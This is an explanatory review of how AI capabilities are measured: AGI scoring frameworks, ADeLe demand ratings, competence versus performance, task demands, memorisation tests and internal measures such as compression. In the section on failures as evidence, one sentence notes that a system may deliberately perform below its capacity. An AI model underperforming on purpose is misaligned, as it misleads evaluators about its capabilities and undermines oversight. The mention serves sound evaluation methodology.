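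Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so they could not retain what a user told them the day before. People work around this by pasting old documents into the model's input, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". An assistant that rereads the transcript of last week's meeting may answer a question about it as well as one that remembers the meeting, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the assistant that rereads to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context. Paul Davis, at the first NIST workshop, thought a difference in VI should imply predictions of this sort.

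The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores, because a system could score 90% in total and still be unable to store any new memories.

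*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because strength in one domain can hide a gap in another. It proposes calculating the total under a range of rules that differ in how much a high score can make up for a low one. One stricter rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its total zero. If a grader instead gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for storage, its geometric mean would rise to 49%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 58%. A rule that exposes gaps can therefore make the total depend heavily on the grade for the weakest domain.

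In August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much stronger models had come out by then, so the 57% score reflects what AI could do in 2025. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed. To succeed on ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by making moves and seeing what happened, which is close to what the framework calls adaptation.

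### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Google DeepMind published a similar framework in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Shane Legg, a co-author, also helped devise the formula for universal intelligence, but this framework produces a profile instead of a single number.

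Testers following the framework would first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The questions should be private, so that no system has seen the answers, and an independent party should check the tasks and results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, the testers would calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 620 out of 1,000 people on the attention tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for attention.

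Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would. Such a system would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample, even if it did not excel at anything.

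Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users rarely get the model on its own. Including the tools can change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Letting the human participants search too makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

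The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Suitable tests did not yet exist for much of the list, so Google DeepMind held a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Entries closed in April, with results due on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, for the executive functions track. A full profile also requires tests of the other nine faculties and the human sample. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of any real system.

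The OECD released its own set of AI capability indicators in June 2025. According to the ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, experts assign the levels rather than deriving them from experiments. The team grants that this is simpler and can help policymakers. It also makes the levels a record of informed opinion about AI systems rather than measurements like test scores.

### Whether tests for people suit machines

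A test can measure different things in people and machines even if the questions are identical. Repeating a list of digits tests how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model can copy a very long list because its input remains available while it answers. That doesn't show that it has an outstanding version of the human ability. People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for textual working memory and none for on-the-spot reasoning. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in different groups. Intelligence tests have failed this condition even between generations in the same country, so there is little reason to assume that they meet it for people and programs.

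In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect the mismatch to last. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Humans and AI systems have different structures and histories, so they should be good at different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman skill with errors that few people would make.

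They conclude that a bizarre mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has broad abilities, even though such scores may go along with other capacities in people. This second conclusion follows directly from how psychologists validate these tests, since all of the supporting correlations come from human test takers.

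Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject any single scale of intelligence. They argue that there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to list or weight them, so for every formula there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. GPT-5's 57% and 74% are a small example of this. A profile needs no weights, but someone still has to choose its headings. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three domains and give speed its own domain. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty and leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. They also list social cognition separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains.

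Strong correlations among AI benchmark scores do not rule out strange intelligence. Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, although the ADeLe Team considers these claims inconsistent. Suppose every model is much better at mathematics than at remembering past conversations, and each new model improves on both. One factor would then describe the differences between models perfectly, but each model's profile would still be very uneven.

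Borrowing a list of abilities from human psychology is risky for the same reason. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that everyone in the sample has, because that ability does not contribute to the differences between them. A list based on differences between people could therefore omit something that nearly all people can do and machines cannot.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human model by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to use human abilities to judge whether AI has reached human level, but it doesn't show that the same categories best describe how a machine works or best predict where it will fail.

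Burnell and colleagues answer that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have others, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses. On this view, a system need not remember a fact the way a person does, as long as it can produce the fact when needed. This answers the objection about mechanisms, but if "memory" is only a name for a group of tasks, a high score summarises performance on those tasks without explaining it. Researchers then have to test whether the score also indicates how the system will do on other tasks, and Burnell and colleagues say that this work is still to be done.

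### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested whether a list of abilities can predict performance. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates every question on 18 scales for how much of each ability it requires. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge.

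The other two describe what makes a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, although none of them requires better arithmetic. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, so a model may have memorised the answer to a question with a low value. Raters also record how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

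Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a written description and three sample questions for each level. In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for it may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Hand-rating thousands of questions would be expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

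To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level of demand at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right.

Suppose a question has a demand of 4 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge, and a system has abilities of 3 and 5.

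| | Question's demand | System's ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 5 | +3 |

The system will probably fail, because the question requires more reasoning than the system can usually manage, and its spare knowledge does not make up for that. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest that it will succeed, since its average ability is 4 and the question's average demand is only 3.

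The prediction is a probability. Suppose the chance of meeting each demand is 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability)), the Rasch formula with demand in place of difficulty. The system has a 27% chance of meeting the demand for reasoning and a 95% chance of meeting the demand for knowledge. If the two are independent and the question requires both, the system's chance of success is 0.27 × 0.95, or about 26%. Unlimited knowledge would raise this only to 27%, but a reasoning ability of 5 would raise it to 70%. A developer could use such a calculation to decide what to improve.

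An ability estimated in this way should depend less on the choice of questions than an accuracy score does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural science questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues also calculate each model's abilities from its own answers alone, so adding a new model does not change the values for older ones, whereas it can in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

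The profile separates the abilities less fully than it appears to. Few questions require only one ability, so for each level on an ability's scale, the researchers use all the questions at that level whose other demands are no higher. A question at level 4 for both reasoning and knowledge counts towards both estimates. If a model fails it because of weak reasoning, its estimated knowledge falls as well.

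### What the profiles and predictions showed

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, from small early ones to OpenAI's o1. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The last result rests on only about 300 questions.

Researchers can also use the ratings to check what benchmarks measure. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can barely distinguish a good model from a very good one. Such differences help explain conflicting reports about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on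 another that demands more.

To make the predictions, the researchers built an assessor for each model, a program that learns from the model's past results to estimate its chance of answering a given question correctly. They compared three kinds of assessor. One used only the demand ratings and the figure for guessing. Another used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. The third was a language model with eight billion parameters that they trained on the full text of the questions.

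They judged the assessors by AUROC, the same measure as Desai and colleagues' AUC. A benchmark average predicts the same chance for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
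| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model. But once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training with the ratings took four seconds for each model studied, compared with 300 hours on one graphics processor for the language model. The ratings were more useful on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, the chances of success estimated from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

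This is better evidence than a profile alone. The people who wrote GPQA Diamond's questions judged poorly how hard language models would find them, so ratings in human terms might not have predicted a model's failures. If the scales had nothing to do with what models find difficult, the assessor could not have outperformed competing methods that had access to the questions' wording.

The demand ratings' advantage over the trained language model was smallest for the models most like those in use today. On new benchmarks, for GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, the demand ratings had an AUROC of 0.826 and the trained language model had 0.740. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figures were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. When a model gets nearly everything right, a predictor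 has few failures to learn from.

Microsoft gives a more flattering figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. This figure seems to come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85, and AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that are correct.

The results also do not directly test the ability profiles, because the assessors never received a model's 18 estimated abilities. They learned which combinations of demands the model tends to fail. Comparing abilities with demands is easier to explain, but Zhou and colleagues recommend using an assessor to make predictions. The evidence therefore mainly supports the ratings of the questions, and supports the estimated abilities only indirectly.

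### Who sets the scales and who rates the questions

The researchers chose the 18 scales themselves, mostly by adapting an earlier list based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Many of the ratings rise and fall together. Those for learning and abstraction, for example, correlate strongly with those for logical reasoning and critical thinking. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales could predict about as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team writes that the choice of list matters little if one then builds predictive models from it.

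That is convenient for anyone who wants predictions, but it weakens the case for treating the 18 values as separate capacities. If quite different lists predict equally well, their success cannot show which list is correct. The ratings might predict well largely because together they indicate a question's overall difficulty. None of the three assessors used a single rating of overall difficulty, which would have been a useful comparison.

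The ratings seem reliable. Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed well, averaging 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. They then settled on joint ratings, which correlated at 0.86 on average with GPT-4o's. But raters can agree with each other and still be wrong about what a question demands of a machine. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on ADeLe, describes a demand as what a fully competent solver must have to answer correctly. A model may answer correctly in another way, such as by recalling a similar problem where a person would have to reason. The atypicality scale is meant to detect this, but the rater can only guess what was in a model's training data.

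GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its ratings predicted its own results better than those of any other model. The two assessors that did not use these ratings also predicted GPT-4o's results best, so the reason is probably not that GPT-4o rated the questions by how difficult they were for it.

Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities they measure as lying on a ratio scale, which would make an ability of 4 twice an ability of 2. Zero has a clear meaning, since a question may require no knowledge of chemistry, for example. The spacing between levels is less certain because the levels rest on written descriptions, and no experiment shows that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Romero and colleagues propose defining each level by the share of people who would succeed, which would give the steps a definite meaning but make the scale depend on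 people again.

The scales are already too short for the best models, some of which have estimated abilities above 5. There are too few hard questions to determine these values, so the researchers had to assume that success would fall to zero by level 20, and they gave this assumption half of the total weight when fitting the curves. They propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10 and above, which would apply only to questions that reach the top of the current scales. The people or language models that rate those questions will have to judge what it takes to solve problems they may not be able to solve themselves.

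## Experiments that separate performance from capacity

The ability profiles in the last section come from answers that each model gave under one set of conditions. Experimenters can measure how much such results depend on the conditions by testing the same subject under different ones. If a rat, a person or a program does much better as soon as someone offers a reward or rewords the question, it probably already had the ability. Psychologists were doing such experiments with rats by 1930.

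### Unrewarded rats in a maze

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze in which doors and curtains hid each junction until the rat reached it. One group found food at the end every day. Another group never did, and the experimenters simply took the rats out when they got there. A third group found no food for ten days and then found it every day from day 11 to day 17. UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* gives approximate numbers of wrong turns per run:

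| Group | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never any food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The rats in the delayed group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their performance until day 12. That day they did as well as rats that had eaten there eleven times. The rats that never got food still made about 16 wrong turns, so an extra day of practice does not explain the improvement. A single meal could hardly have taught the delayed group the route either. They must have learned much of it in the first eleven runs without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning.

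The result was hard to reconcile with theories in which rewards build habits. Clark Hull's later formula for habit strength counts only rewarded trials, so the delayed group's eleven runs should have produced no more habit than one rewarded run.

Tolman concluded that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 psychology textbooks and objected to two common claims: that such experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, and that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. For example, leaving the maze may have been a relief, which would have rewarded even the unfed rats. The delayed group's 16 wrong turns on day 11 still understated what they had learned, however they learned and stored it.

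### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does with that knowledge. A native English speaker may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a long sentence with nested clauses, and still know English grammar. But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself. Competence is the knowledge behind a capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models.

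Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines rarely consider the distinction between performance and competence. The paper proposes three rules for fair comparisons, based mainly on studies of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture.

One rule is to give machines the same limits that people have. Engineers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people notice nothing. The classifier receives the image file directly, while people look at a screen with eyes that blur fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers. Changes that made these classifiers call a cat a dog had to add visibly doglike features, and people who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

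Giving people the same limits as machines can also help separate performance from capacity. Image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes it seem less absurd that they confidently label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list too, people's choices agreed with the machines' more often than chance would predict.

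A fair comparison of people and machines sometimes requires different test material for each. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is smaller than a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which came from experiments on people, and some researchers concluded that classifiers recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from people. When Funke and colleagues used patches chosen by testing machines, the classifiers' accuracy also dropped sharply.

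Some differences remain after such adjustments. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words but never the grammar. Kim and colleagues trained nine classifiers to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. People find this task easy when given the same two answers to choose from. The result is evidence of a real gap in the classifiers of that time, but not in today's models, which can solve much harder puzzles about abstract relations.

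One of Firestone's examples does not hold capacity fixed. Many classifiers label a cat with the texture of elephant skin an elephant, but they learn to use shape if they are trained on pictures in which texture is no help. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along but didn't need to. But new training changes the system, so the experiment shows that such a network can learn to use shape, not that the original network could already do so.

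A comparison can also be unfair because it scores animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." On ARC-AGI-1, for instance, a model that scores 80% looks weak compared with the two people who solved nearly every task, but strong compared with the average online worker.

### Incentives and retests in people

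*Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to take an intelligence test with or without a material reward for doing well. Among 2,008 participants, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gains were larger for people who started with low scores.

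Critics later objected that the analysis included work by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to making false statements in research grant applications. His studies reported some of the largest gains, so the true average is probably smaller than reported. In *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (2022), Bates and Gignac also found a smaller effect in adult volunteers. Even if the average effect is small, the few people who hardly try may score far below their ability.

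Taking a test again also raises scores. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in Selection*, combined results from 134,436 people and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. The gain was larger when people had coaching or saw identical questions the second time. The test-takers probably didn't become more intelligent between tests, but this doesn't establish which score is more accurate. The second score is more accurate if the instructions confused people the first time, while the first is more accurate if people remembered some of the answers when they retook the test.

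### Extra demands on language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied a problem familiar from research on children. A child who has an ability may still fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

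Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in four areas. In two of these areas, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the less demanding version, the researchers only checked which of these two answers the model assigned a higher probability.

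For the other two areas, they compared asking a model about language with measuring the probabilities it assigns to words. A tester can ask a model which is more grammatical, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Alternatively, the tester can check whether the model gives the first sentence a higher probability. A model might fail the direct question because it does not understand what "grammatically correct" means or how to respond, even though its predictions follow the rules of grammar.

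For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Suppose a small model gets 60% by choosing and 20% by writing, and a large one gets 90% and 75%. The gaps are

small model: ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 1.79
large model: ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

so the extra demand hurts the small model more. Hu and Frank found this pattern in analogical reasoning, word prediction and grammar, where the relation between model size and the gap was statistically significant. It was not significant for trick questions like the one about the coat. They also tested one model at ten stages of its training, on analogies and word prediction, and the easier methods revealed its abilities earlier.

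Luck may account for part of the gap in reasoning. A model guessing at random will sometimes pick the right answer from a short list, but it will almost never write that answer. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gets 50% right with either method, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046). The evidence from word prediction is stronger (p = 0.005), and it does not depend on guessing because the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the correct word.

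More capable models can also fail because of extra demands. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, and found that accuracy collapsed as the stacks grew taller. The models had to list every move, and a stack of n disks requires at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 1,023 right only about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023).

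Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that such a test confuses reasoning with typing out a long list. Models did well when Lawsen asked them for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. This avoids the long answer, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Neither test settles how well they could plan a solution to a puzzle they had never seen.

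Such demands can still hold back leading models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness reflected both its ability to work out the games and the limits on its memory.

### Fresh questions and remembered answers

The experiments so far raised scores that were too low. A tester can find scores that are too high by changing the question in a way that should not matter to someone with the ability. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning* describes how Tolman, Benjamin Ritchie and Daniel Kalish did this with rats in 1946. After the rats had learned a roundabout path to food, the experimenters replaced part of it with straight alleys that fanned out in many directions. A rat that had memorised a series of turns would have no reason to prefer any of the new alleys, but most rats chose the one that pointed most directly at the food.

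Language models have sometimes done worse on such tests. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that scored well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It relied heavily on shortcuts, such as accepting the second sentence if all its words appeared in the first. This shortcut wrongly accepts "The plumber was late" as following from "The nurse who called the plumber was late". When the researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell sharply.

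*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested whether models had memorised the school word problems in GSM8K by giving them new, human-written problems of the same style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the original questions tended to show larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that had probably memorised some questions solved many of the new ones, so memorisation accounted for only part of their scores.

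Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found larger gaps in *GSM-Symbolic* when they added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, someone picks kiwis on three days, and the added remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by about 65 points for the worst-affected model. These drops are harder to interpret than those on the new problems. A reader may reasonably assume that every detail in a school problem is relevant, so the altered problems test both arithmetic and the ability to ignore a misleading hint.

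### What a model would do if it tried

These experiments assume that we can define what it means for a model to have a capability. Succeeding once is not enough, because a program that prints random words will occasionally print the right answer. Succeeding reliably under some set of conditions is not enough either. If a tester tells a model to answer 83 to every question and then asks for 47 + 36, the model will be right every time, but this is no evidence that it can add.

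Some philosophers have applied to AI models an older analysis of human abilities, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore. On that analysis, Nadia can swim a length if she would succeed when she tried. Similarly, a model can do a task if, under some set of prompts and settings, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

Because it is hard to say what trying means for a program, the proposal defines it without attributing a will to the model. A model counts as trying to add if the best explanation of its answer is that the answer was directed at adding rather than at something else, such as repeating a number from the prompt. One can test this by changing the question. The answer should change if 47 becomes 48, but not if "What is 47 + 36?" becomes "What is the sum of 47 and 36?" The model that always answers 83 fails because it ignores the change to 48. A model that answers 73 because it forgets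 to carry the one may pass, since trying does not require success.

A tester would then discard the answers that fail this check. Suppose a model gets 57 of 100 sums right, but misreads the format of 40 others and replies with something unrelated. Its success rate on the sums it tried is 57 out of 60, or 95%. The account separates the ability to add from the demands of the task. It also doesn't count remembering answers as adding, because a model that only remembers them will fail on new numbers.

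However, discarding answers can make a model look too capable. If it attempts only three sums and gets all three right, its 100% success rate means very little. The check is also difficult to apply to some tasks. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a model can no longer rely on memory. And since Block's lookup machine would react to every change in the same way as the speaker it copies, a tester would have to look inside to tell them apart.

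The phrase "some set of prompts and settings" needs limits too. A prompt that explains how to solve each problem, or software that does most of the planning, could let a weak model succeed. One reasonable response is to treat a model plus elaborate software as a new system and credit the ability to the combination.

### Why success and failure count differently

If having a capability means being able to succeed under at least some conditions, one success is enough to establish it, provided the tester has ruled out luck, memorised answers and hints in the prompt. A failure shows only that the system did not succeed under the conditions tested. Nobody can try every prompt, tool and incentive, and a system may perform below its capacity on purpose.

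A single wrong answer is especially weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that the error may come from an ambiguous question, an unlucky output or scoring software that misreads the answer. It recommends looking for consistent results across groups of similar questions before drawing that conclusion.

Repeated failures can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose that half of all models have the ability, that a test brings it out in 70% of those that have it, and that 5% of the others pass by luck or memory. A model that passes then has a 93% chance of having the ability (0.35 / 0.375), and one that fails has a 24% chance (0.15 / 0.625). If a model fails three such tests that use independent methods, the chance falls to about 3%. The methods are rarely independent, because testers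 tend to try similar prompts, so three failures are usually weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Teaching the chimpanzee Nim sign language was more informative than another attempt at speech would have been, because it removed the most obvious obstacle, which was that chimpanzees have difficulty producing speech sounds.

Trying more methods also makes a misleading success more likely. If a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. A tester who has searched for the best prompt should therefore retest it on questions that weren't used in the search.

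## Measuring the inside of the system instead of its behaviour

Experimenters who change the prompt or the reward still have to score answers. Examining the system itself would be simpler, as a mechanic can measure an engine without driving the car. Scientists have hoped to do this with brains since at least the early 1800s, and engineers now have machines whose internal parts they can inspect completely.

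### Brain size and reaction time

Early researchers measured people's heads and often used educational achievement as a stand-in for intelligence. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) later allowed researchers to measure the brains of living people. The first MRI study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ, but most later studies found weaker ones. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples, totalling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24. Brain volume therefore explains about 6% of the variation in test scores.

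Pietschnig and colleagues also repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices of studies and methods. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting had probably inflated the estimates somewhat. A single large sample avoids differences between studies. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, which accounts for just under 8% of the variation.

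A correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ is of little use for judging individuals. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ of 103.6. If both quantities follow a bell curve, choosing the larger-brained of two random people would identify the higher scorer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More detailed scans have not helped much so far. Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024), in *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, found in several datasets that adding the thickness of the brain's outer layer to its volume did not reliably improve predictions of IQ.

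Other psychologists hoped to explain intelligence by how fast nerves carry signals, and used reaction time as a clue to that speed. Schubert's (2019) *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined 23 datasets covering 3,767 people.

| Responses compared with ability scores | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | −0.18 | 3% |
| Average | −0.28 | 8% |
| Slowest | −0.33 | 11% |

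The correlations are negative because people with higher scores take less time. People's fastest responses are the least informative about their scores, perhaps because lapses of attention affect slower responses more. If nerve speed were the main cause of the correlations, one might expect the fastest responses to be the most informative, since they come closest to what the nerves can do. Reaction time is also a kind of performance, because the experimenter records how quickly someone presses a button and infers what happened inside the person.

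### Counting what a machine contains

Messina, Meystel and Reeker wrote in 2001 that one can "get into the heads" of artifacts more readily than of humans. Their paper, *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems*, proposes examining a machine's ontology, its internal catalogue of objects, actions and the relations between them. A broad ontology covers many subjects, and a deep one makes fine distinctions within them. Programmers who had written such a catalogue themselves could print it out, but a modern language model contains billions of parameters, none of them labelled "window" or "lift".

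Some properties of a model are still easy to count, including its parameters, its training compute (the number of calculations used to train it) and its context length (how much text it can take into account at once). *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) compared the size of 80 models with how well they predicted newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code.

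They expressed prediction as compression. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store a token with probability p, so a token takes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half and 3 bits if the probability was one eighth. The compression rate is the total number of bits divided by the original size of the text in bits. A rate of 7% means the text would shrink to 7% of its size, so a lower rate is better.

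For a model with P billion parameters, the curve that best fitted the results was

rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

This curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models. It gives rates of about 8.5% for 1 billion parameters, 7.5% for 4 billion and 6.8% for 16 billion, so each fourfold increase in size helps less than the one before. But size explains just under half of the variation in problem solving, as measured by Kearns's general factor for puzzle scores.

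Newer models can also match older ones that are much larger. The table shows average rates from Tan and colleagues on text collected in July 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 13.0 billion | 7.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8.0 billion | 6.79% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2026 | 4.2 billion | 6.98% |

Qwen3.5 4B has less than a third as many parameters as Llama 2 13B but compresses the text better. The comparison favours the newer model a little, because text from 2026 mentions events and software that could not have been in a 2023 model's training data. The newer model may also have trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so training a 4-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about three times as much compute as training a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion.

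Even models of the same size, trained with the same compute, can perform differently. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with randomly chosen settings, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The size and training compute of such a model are therefore not enough to tell whether its developers chose good settings.

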